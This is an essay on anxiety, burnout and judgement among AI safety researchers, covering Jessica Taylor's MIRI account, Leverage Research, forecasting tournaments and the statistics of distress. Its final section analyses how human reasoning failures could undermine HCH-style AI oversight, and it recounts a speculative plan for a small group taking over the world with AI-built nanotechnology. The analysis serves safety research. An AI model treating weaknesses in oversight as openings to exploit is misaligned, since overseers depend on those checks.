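Whether to have a child despite high odds of catastrophe depends partly on a moral question that forecasts can't settle. Mowshowitz thinks a short life can be well worth having, but someone else might think it wrong to create a child who may die in terror. The parent also has to live with the fear. Duleba has three children and can barely breathe when she thinks directly about their lives being cut short, though she doesn't suggest that she regrets having them.

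Duleba is also less attached to ordinary plans than Mowshowitz. She expects so much upheaval that conventional career and retirement plans are unlikely to serve people well, and she suggests an even mix of work and play from now on. She recommends being a bit more like the grasshopper in the fable, which plays while an ant stores food for the winter, and later starves. One reader imagined a grasshopper that copies the ant and gets eaten by a bird before winter. Another imagined it surviving the winter in misery and dying of old age just before spring. Duleba and Mowshowitz would probably both approve of a person who keeps a pension and also takes the holiday this year.

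Some people make the threat more bearable by comparing it with ordinary death. In *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, Ozy admits that it would be upsetting to learn that only five years of life remained instead of the expected 47. The people Ozy interviewed found this reaction naive because a car accident, cancer or a nuclear war could always have killed Ozy early. In their view, AI makes an old problem much worse but doesn't create a new one.

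One critic rejected the comparison with ordinary mortality because they were trying to finish specific pieces of work. Someone who loves a project can die hoping that others will complete it or at least benefit from it, but if everyone dies, nobody will be left to do either. The comparison helps with the fear of one's own death, but it does much less for people whose sense of purpose depends on a world that continues after them.

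### Decide to stay sane

Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He gave a fuller answer in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* in December 2025, at the request of Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong. He doubted it would help more than a few people.

Yudkowsky is a novelist as well as a researcher, and he sees going mad because the world is ending as a cliché that he wouldn't write for an intelligent character. He also refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself. He recalls a person who believed, years before modern AI, that they were about to build artificial general intelligence. After talking to him, they began to agonise about having almost destroyed the world. They had come nowhere near doing so, but Yudkowsky thought this response would have been a mistake even if they had come close, because it was a new way to put themselves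 at the centre of the story.

His remaining method is to decide to stay sane, which he explains with the example of getting out of bed. He sometimes gets up by picturing himself rising a few seconds from now and letting his body carry it out. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He thinks the process can also work in reverse, so people who keep telling themselves that anyone would fall apart in their situation may be making a plan to fall apart. He therefore avoids expecting any particular breakdown of himself, and he insists that this is different from believing something false because it is useful.

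Yudkowsky concludes that sanity is a "skill issue", meaning that people may be able to learn it. He makes an exception for illness. If a person behaves strangely because of a problem with brain chemistry, medication may work faster and better than clear thinking, which may not work at all.

Arnold said similar remarks had helped him, because he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk and realised he could choose not to be. Another reader suggested that people don't usually fall apart in a disaster, because human ancestors often faced the destruction of their families or tribes, and those who fell apart would have been less likely to survive.

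Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, raised the most important difficulty. Yudkowsky describes how to avoid doing something obviously crazy, but a person whose whole sense of meaning rested on leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be. Someone suggested a minimum plan of staying still and dying quietly, which he could replace whenever he thought of a better one. This is a fair answer if the only aim is to avoid making things worse, but it doesn't help a person who wants a reason to go to work.

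Another commenter thought that staying sane also required continuing to learn from what happens. Contempt for drama can get in the way. A journalist who asks how someone is coping may want an easy story, or may be frightened and ready to listen. Yudkowsky said he can usually tell the difference from tone and context, but someone who dismisses the question too quickly could lose a chance to inform the public.

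Yudkowsky's advice may be most harmful to people who are already unwell. A reader who, like makataomu, mistakes poor mental health for a lack of discipline might take "skill issue" as confirmation, although Yudkowsky says he means the phrase to offer hope and not to make anyone feel guilty. One supporter of the post had once asked a friend with a serious problem whether she had considered not having it, and the friend said this cured her. The supporter still expected the same advice to be profoundly unhelpful to more than 95% of people in the friend's position. If that guess is roughly right, the norm suits people who are inclined to dramatise but are otherwise well, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a colleague who can't sleep.

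### Stop admiring overwork

Under this norm, the community would stop rewarding the competition over who works hardest that Greenberg described, whereas the earlier norms are changes individuals make to how they think or live. One person who goes home at six may look less committed than colleagues who stay, even if everyone would get more done by leaving then.

This makes the norm hard for one person to adopt alone. Suppose two fellows are competing for one job, and their manager judges commitment by who is in the office at night. Each gains by staying later than the other, but if both stay until ten, neither gains an advantage and both are tired. A manager could end the contest by judging finished work and not praising late hours, while a talk about self-care wouldn't change what the manager rewards. Alarm can also become competitive. One of Valentine's readers had watched friends compete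 to seem the most worried about each new AI model, as if the most frightened person must be the cleverest.

The proposal is to replace guilt with another reason to work. Soares's *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays from the 2010s, is still among the community's best-known writing on motivation. In it he advises people to stop doing things because they "should" and to look at what would happen if they didn't do them. A researcher who feels that she should review a colleague's paper might notice that the colleague will miss a deadline without her help and that she cares about this, which gives her a reason to do it. If she finds that nothing would be lost, she can drop the task.

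Valentine makes a similar point about the whole community. He joined it in 2011, when people were excited about becoming saner and building a good future, and he thinks nothing has replaced that hope since it faded. He suspects that people who think only about avoiding doom would be happier, and perhaps more effective, if they had a future to aim for.

Guilt may be useful, though. If harshness with oneself often gets results, as Greenberg concedes, someone who drops guilt before finding another motive might do less for a while. That would matter to anyone who thinks the next two years are decisive, but so would the collapse that often follows months of driving oneself, and nobody has measured which does more harm.

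People can also turn rest into another duty. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, wrote in 2020 about the hundreds of people she had talked to as they came to take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. Some could no longer buy a hot chocolate without asking whether it meant they didn't care. She imagined one of them, a good effective altruist planning not to burn out, sitting on a beach because it was on their to-do list. That person is following the norm but getting little from it. They may need an afternoon with no purpose, which is difficult to recommend without giving it one.

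### Organised help and the evidence for it

People who can't put any of this into practice alone can get help from several places. Participants in Rethink Wellbeing's programme work through its course together in online peer groups. This is cheaper than individual therapy and provides company, which may matter as much as the exercises for people who live far from the main hubs. The organisation says participants gain four to eight productive hours a week.

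These are participants' own estimates, and Rethink Wellbeing does not seem to have published a randomised comparison with people who didn't take the course. Trials in the general population have repeatedly found that guided self-help based on cognitive behavioural therapy reduces anxiety and depression, so the groups probably have some effect. But those trials mostly measured symptoms, and the fears of the people in them usually had less support from expert opinion than a fear of AI does.

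Rethink Wellbeing could probably run a test in which randomly chosen applicants start later than the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate benefit, half a standard deviation on a symptom scale, the test would need about 64 people in each group. Detecting a small benefit of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 390 in each, which is probably more than the community could supply in a year. Even a good result would need some caution, because people on a waiting list may put off seeking other help and do worse than they otherwise would.

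No controlled trial seems to have tested any of the six norms in this community. The evidence consists of what the people who proposed them reported about themselves and what readers wrote in reply, usually within days. People the advice had failed were less likely to come back months later and say so.

Members can also find therapists and coaches who know the field through directories such as the list in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. Coaches say few people use them. Some may not know the lists exist. One reader who still returned periodically to Duleba's essay asked whether there was an online support group for people with this problem, or even just a space where they could see that they weren't alone. Others may be waiting until things get worse. Makataomu advises doing something about one's mental health "before it does something to you", and would have liked to read such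 a warning a year earlier.

Some people are reluctant to explain the problem to those closest to them. Duleba guessed that the reader who envied his wife was hiding his distress to avoid frightening her, and hoped he had someone else to talk to who already knew about the problem and had got further in accepting it. Community members sometimes offer each other this kind of support informally. Under Yudkowsky's post, a doctoral student in clinical psychology who had recovered from a similar fear offered to talk to an AI researcher worried about futures full of suffering. The student had probably read the same material already, and told the researcher not to worry about passing the fear on.

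## How reliable people are when catastrophe is their daily subject

The strain on the AI safety community also matters to people outside it. Governments depend on its members to test AI models, journalists quote their forecasts, and much of what the public knows about what happens inside AI companies comes from them. How far anyone should rely on them depends on whether they keep working, judge soundly and report truthfully.

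A person can be reliable in one way and unreliable in another. A tester who never misses a day may be a poor forecaster, and a researcher who has been off sick for months may still have good judgement and describe a former employer accurately.

### Whether people keep working

Most people in AI safety seem to keep working in the field. Although 45% of Greenberg's respondents had at least considered cutting back or leaving, about 80% of MATS alumni are still in AI safety. Staff at the UK institute who were signed off work with stress still had jobs to return to.

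Believing that the stakes are enormous can motivate people as well as exhaust them. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected with small groups in or near the rationalist movement. Several of the groups had gone badly wrong, but Benton House, the first rationalist group house, was a success. Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed. On tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He did learn, and his mood improved. He thinks nobody can live like that forever. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities.

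Effort is a poor guide to judgement, though. The student who wrote *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes crying one night over the coming destruction of everything, then resolving to drop out of Stanford and work on alignment. That shows great commitment, but not whether dropping out was wise. Someone who replied had left AI safety for a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning and wished they had done so sooner. They may have judged their own situation very well, even though they stopped working on the problem.

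### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

The most detailed account of a breakdown in the field is Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017, and she describes her time there and at events run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). She wrote it after a former member of Leverage Research, another Bay Area organisation, published a painful account of life there. Taylor thought most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

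She had turned down a better-paid job at Google to work on alignment. At first she greatly enjoyed the research, and she still counts some of it among her best. The atmosphere changed in 2017, when several leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner. A prominent researcher was telling people it would arrive in 5 to 15 years.

MIRI then became very secretive. Taylor says researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, but to go to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch. When she planned a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, colleagues discouraged her, saying that open discussion among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. She doubted that human-level AI was close, and someone told her this meant she must believe she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust.

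In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once, and she had lost days of sleep. She believed that she was evil by nature and had destroyed large parts of the world with demonic powers. For several days she kept still because she feared that moving would hurt the people around her. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and another two in a halfway house. She was then severely depressed for months, and four years later she had still not fully recovered.

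Taylor connects her delusions to her job. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post could help destroy the world, so she thinks it is hardly surprising that she came to believe she could destroy it with her thoughts.

She also counts at least three other people in the immediate social circle who went into psychiatric hospitals, though she says most people there had no such episode. It is hard to tell whether this number is unusual. About 1% of American adults receive inpatient mental health treatment each year, so we would expect four or five cases over three years in a circle of 150 people. First episodes of psychosis are much rarer, at roughly 27 per 100,000 people a year. If all four cases were first episodes, the expected number in the same circle would be about 0.1, and four would be very striking. In a circle of 3,000 people, the expected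 number would be about 2.4, and somewhat higher because most members were young. Nobody has said how many people belonged to the circle, and the people who later described it already knew who had become ill.

### The dispute over what caused it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, gave a different explanation in a comment under Taylor's post. He said she had belonged to a group around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, who in Alexander's view encouraged people to distrust the community's institutions and take drugs. Alexander thought this had caused most of the cases, and that MIRI had been right to be concerned when Taylor talked about demons and auras. He admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point.

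Taylor's post had a score above 200 before Alexander's comment. By December the post was at 61 and the comment was at 382. Some voters may have been objecting mainly to what she had left out, which Yudkowsky and others called a serious omission.

Alexander later spoke to Vassar, who rejected his explanation, and Alexander added a correction to the comment. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist social network. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread, which Vassar denied.

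Taylor replied at length in December. Her *Occupational Infohazards* (2021) takes its title from the term for information that can do harm if people learn it. She says she had been taking psychedelics before she talked to Vassar much, and that she already sensed something was wrong at MIRI. Mutual friends looked after her at home for a week and then, in contact with Vassar, decided to send her to hospital. Two other people who had been psychotic and knew him well said he was not the main cause of their illness. A third cited a fixation on Vassar as a trigger, but had mostly encountered his ideas through other people.

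She mainly blames the way her job was set up. Her work required her to think about extreme scenarios, including one in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people. She was under pressure to see herself as someone who could cause such a thing, and she could discuss it with very few people. She says the secrecy was worse for her than the ideas. She guesses, with much uncertainty, that MIRI's two most prominent figures each contributed more than Vassar did, but she thinks that blaming individuals largely misses the point.

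| Proposed cause | Reason to believe it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about AI | Her delusions were about destroying the world, which she thought about at work | Most colleagues had similar beliefs and did not become psychotic |
| Secrecy | She couldn't test her fears by talking about them | Other researchers worked under the same rules |
| Particular people | Several people who became ill knew Vassar or his friends | At least two former MIRI employees became psychotic without much contact with him |
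| Drugs and lack of sleep | Both can bring on psychosis | She had taken psychedelics before, and sleeplessness can be an early symptom |
| Earlier vulnerability | She took the drugs to treat problems she already had | Many people with such problems never become psychotic |

The match between Taylor's delusions and her job is weaker evidence than it looks that the work made her ill. People with psychosis usually form delusions from what they already think about. A devout person may fear the devil, and someone who spends all day on AI catastrophe may fear having caused one. Taylor would probably have had delusions about the end of the world whether the work made her ill or only supplied the theme.

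Psychiatrists commonly explain psychosis as the result of vulnerability combined with stress, so all five causes could have contributed. If they did, it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible. No one can know what would have happened in 2017 without the drugs or the secrecy, and the case has too many possible causes to show how AI safety work affects an ordinary employee.

### Outside checks

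Whatever made Taylor ill, she describes working conditions that could also lead healthy people into error. Researchers who can't ask colleagues what they are doing can't notice when two of them rely on incompatible assumptions. The reasons for the secrecy were partly secret, so staff and donors couldn't judge whether it was necessary. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017. Difficult research often disappoints, but secrecy means fewer people can see early that a line of work is failing.

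Brennan found the same problem in a more extreme form at Leverage Research, which set out to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its research groups hid their work from one another, so the sensible groups couldn't restrain the others. Some staff began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that spread between people. Many came to believe the occult was a real force, and staff eventually had to arrange the grocery rota around these beliefs.

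In Brennan's interviews, groups with a practical task tended to stay healthy, while those that spent hours every day discussing psychology, especially their own members' feelings and motives, tended to go wrong. Someone who concludes after ten hours of talk that a friend's subconscious is hostile may never discover their mistake, whereas a programmer finds out whether the program runs.

Brennan and Taylor disagree about how CFAR compares with Leverage. Taylor thought CFAR's circle had in some ways handled strange beliefs worse, because people couldn't discuss them openly. Brennan thinks CFAR was never nearly as bad as Leverage. It mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and dropped those that didn't seem to help. Brennan is a rationalist with personal ties to the subject, and the interviewees, who included former partners and a friend's family, were unusually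 candid. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are no more dysfunctional than others and only have more interesting reasons for their dysfunction.

Many alignment researchers publish their experiments, and the UK institute's testers get results from real models, so both have checks that Leverage's psychologists lacked. Forecasts of extinction are harder to check, because if one proved correct, nobody would be left to learn from it.

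### The argument from distress to poor judgement

Critics sometimes use accounts like Taylor's to dismiss the whole field. Their argument has three steps:

1. People who deal with the prospect of catastrophe every day become distressed.
2. Distress impairs judgement.
3. So the judgement of people who deal with the prospect of catastrophe every day deserves less trust.

The first premise is partly true but too broad. Many of Greenberg's respondents were anxious, but few seemed ill, and nobody has separated the effect of the subject matter from that of the job. A critic who uses the premise against a particular researcher would have to know that the researcher is distressed.

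The second premise has better support. Grant Shields and colleagues combined many laboratory experiments in 2016 and found that acute stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Maria Panagioti and colleagues reviewed studies of more than 42,000 doctors in 2018 and found that burnt-out doctors had about twice the odds of being involved in incidents that endangered patients. However, many of those doctors reported the incidents themselves, and a serious mistake may itself cause burnout.

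Fear also raises people's estimates of risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted some Americans to feel afraid and others to feel angry, then asked them about future risks. The frightened people gave higher estimates than the angry people. If the same happens with AI, a p(doom) that someone writes down while frightened is probably too high.

Some psychologists have argued that mildly depressed people see the world more accurately than cheerful people do. The idea comes from experiments published in 1979, in which depressed students were better at noticing when they had no control over a light. Amelia Dev and colleagues tried to replicate the finding with larger samples in 2022 and could not, so there is little reason to treat gloom as a sign of accurate judgment.

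The laboratory findings transfer imperfectly to AI forecasts because the experimenters tested people within minutes of stressing them. A researcher may form a view of AI over several years, write down the reasons and hear from calm critics, which gives them many chances to catch an error. This process helps less if the critics all share the same fear or if secrecy prevents outside criticism.

Taylor's case also shows that people can fear something they think is unlikely. She had fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her, but says she would have bet heavily against it if asked. She has since called the fear a cognitive error.

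### From impaired judgement to distrust

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion requires further assumptions, such as that people formed their view of AI while they were distressed, or that distress keeps them holding it. But for at least two people, the belief did not depend on distress. The 24-year-old who spent a year weeping at night over *AGI Ruin* still took the risk seriously after calming down. The forum reader accepted the argument four years before the attack on Hugging Face and felt the danger only after it.

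Distress doesn't necessarily make people more alarmed about AI. Around 2017, Taylor doubted that human-level AI was near, and by her account MIRI's leaders were pressing shorter timelines on her. She was the most distressed person in that dispute, so discounting her views for that reason would have meant discounting the less alarming side. Distress can also make people too hopeful, as Yudkowsky complained of those who assume problems away.

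The argument also leaves open whose judgement deserves more trust. People who build AI products may be calmer, but their careers and shares depend on continuing that work, which gives them reasons to avoid a frightening conclusion. To show that the worried group has worse judgement, critics would need to compare its record with another group's.

Some evidence of poor judgement in the community has nothing to do with catastrophe, because it consists of mistakes that many calm managers also make, such as misjudging beginners. One person who replied to *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior figure at a 2015 CFAR workshop told them they were probably not clever enough for alignment. The senior figure admitted the mistake two years later.

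### Whether anyone has measured their accuracy

No published study seems to have tested whether anxious or burnt-out people in AI safety make worse forecasts than their calmer colleagues. The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

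Short-term questions allow a check on people whose long-term forecasts can't be checked yet. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and scores on AI tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute wanted to learn, among other things, whether people who were more accurate on such questions tended to hold particular views about existential risk. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

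The experts were much more worried about extinction by AI than the superforecasters were. The two groups were similarly accurate on the short-term questions, which gives no reason to think the more worried group is worse at forecasting in general, but also doesn't show that the experts are right about AI. Few of the experts worked in the AI safety community, most of the questions weren't about AI, and someone can predict the price of solar power well and still misjudge superintelligence. The institute published nothing on how distressed its participants were.

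A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask the staff of several organisations to forecast events that will happen or fail to happen within three months, such as whether a model will reach a certain score. On the same day, each person would fill in the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire. The usual measure of accuracy for one forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

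A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. After two years, the researchers could compare each person's forecasts from their more anxious months with those from their calmer ones. That would avoid mistaking a lasting difference between people for an effect of anxiety.

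The study should also check whether people overestimate the chance of harm when they are anxious. If harmful events that people rated at 60% in anxious months happened only 40% of the time, anxiety would be a likely reason. A clear result could weaken or strengthen the case against the community's judgement, but it would apply only to forecasts for the next few months, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100.

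### Whether they report truthfully

Taylor's account shows how people can disagree about what happened without anyone lying. Soares, her boss at the time, wrote under her post that he thought she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". He also recognised some of the conversations but felt she had misunderstood him.

Taylor had written that Soares often spoke of the need for a plan to save the world. Her example was a plan in which a limited AI designs nanotechnology, people use the nanotechnology to make a computer copy of a human mind, and a small group then takes over the world. Soares replied that this had been his best concrete idea and that he had little confidence in it. He thought she might have taken "we" to mean MIRI when he meant humanity, and he remembered regular misunderstandings of this kind. She linked to his reply from her post and told him she hadn't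 meant that the group had to be MIRI.

They also disagree about another conversation. Taylor recalls Soares saying that the pieces needed to build human-level AI probably already existed, and encouraging her to work out how they fitted together. She thought this was absurd and concluded that he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge. He says he did not think the claim was likely and did not expect either of them to find a workable design. She added his reply to her post but defended her interpretation as reasonable at the time.

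Both of them could be honest. Each is reconstructing a conversation from about four years earlier, and one of them became seriously ill soon after it. A psychotic episode calls for caution about memories of the worst weeks, but it doesn't make someone unreliable about everything. Soares confirmed that several of the conversations took place, and the 2020 report confirms that MIRI's research had disappointed. Outsiders can be more confident about those parts than about what anyone meant by a particular sentence.

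Silence probably distorts the record more than lying does. Taylor waited about four years to speak publicly, partly out of fear and partly to avoid hurting former colleagues. She says executives discouraged people from revealing things that might damage the reputations of MIRI and CFAR. She also says that when people connected with the community died by suicide, others kept the circumstances quiet because they thought the information dangerous. Discretion about a suicide can protect the family's privacy and vulnerable readers, but if people are as discreet about every breakdown, the community will have trouble learning from any of them.

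Reports from AI companies can be easier to check when several employees speak, as Hubinger and others did after Coxon resigned. If Coxon is right that senior staff sound calmer in public than in private, their public statements understate how worried they are. Competition to seem the most worried would lead people to overstate their worry. The public can't correct for either tendency without knowing which speakers have it.

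### Two opposite conclusions from the same distress

Some people conclude from the distress in the AI safety community that its warnings are symptoms and can safely be ignored. Others conclude that the danger must be real, because nobody would suffer like this over something they didn't believe.

One commenter on the post *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* asked why, if the community is broken, it would be broken in just the right way to reach the correct conclusion about doom. The commenter suggested that the writer imagine having studied deep learning and neuroscience instead of reading rationalist essays, and consider whether they would then find the arguments for doom convincing.

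Others replied that many machine-learning researchers were worried too, and cited a survey in which the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extinction-level outcome. Someone objected that some of those researchers had picked up their concern from LessWrong. A hundred experts who are worried because they all read one essay provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached the view separately. The commenter accepted that selection also works the other way, since people who think the risk is low are more likely to take jobs building AI.

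Tracing where a belief came from helps establish how many people reached it independently. It can't settle whether the belief is true, because people can learn a sound argument from a miserable group, so someone still has to examine the argument.

Suffering is some evidence of sincerity. Few people would fake a year of nightly weeping, so such accounts weaken the suspicion that warnings about AI are all marketing. But sincere people are often wrong. In 2011, followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping gave up jobs and savings because they expected the Day of Judgement on 21 May. Frightened people are also sometimes right. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets, wrote to his managers of his "very real fear" of losing a flight because of faulty seals. The shuttle Challenger broke apart the following January after a seal failed.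 Unlike Camping's followers, Boisjoly had evidence that other engineers could inspect.

A simple calculation shows why distress says so little about the danger. Start with a 10% chance that the warnings are true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Distress should change those odds only if believers are more likely to be distressed when the warnings are true than when they are false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of distress if true ÷ chance of distress if false)

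A person who believes that everyone may die will probably be frightened whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the chance that it is real is 10% before we consider believers' anxiety. If 54% of believers would be anxious in either case, the chance stays at 10%. If real danger makes believers slightly more anxious because they see worse evidence, so that 60% are anxious when the danger is real and 50% when it isn't, the chance rises to about 12%. If anxious people are instead drawn to false alarms, and the two figures are reversed, it falls to about 8%. The 54% comes from Greenberg's survey and the other percentages are invented, but anxiety would have to be much more common in one case than in the other to change the chance much.

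### What this means for oversight by long deliberation

Some proposals for controlling AI rely on extended human reasoning. In Paul Christiano's HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Developers would train an AI system to approximate the whole group's answer. The proposal assumes that the person reasons steadily. If everyone asks ten copies and the consultation goes three levels down, 1,111 people take part. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance that a disturbing thought badly disrupts their reasoning, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 67%. The damage depends on whether the copy who consulted them notices the mistake. Copies of one person probably share weak points, so they may all miss it.

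The accounts in this field are only indirect evidence about such a system. Taylor had a career at stake, friends who were also colleagues and two years of exposure, while each copy might work for an hour and carry nothing forward. Leverage's experience is a closer warning, because people there reasoned together for years with too few outside checks. More discussion doesn't guarantee agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people worked together to find out why they disagreed about AI. The worried participants had put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants did identify questions that should be settled by 2030, so they can check their views against events, and a group of copies would need a similar outside check.
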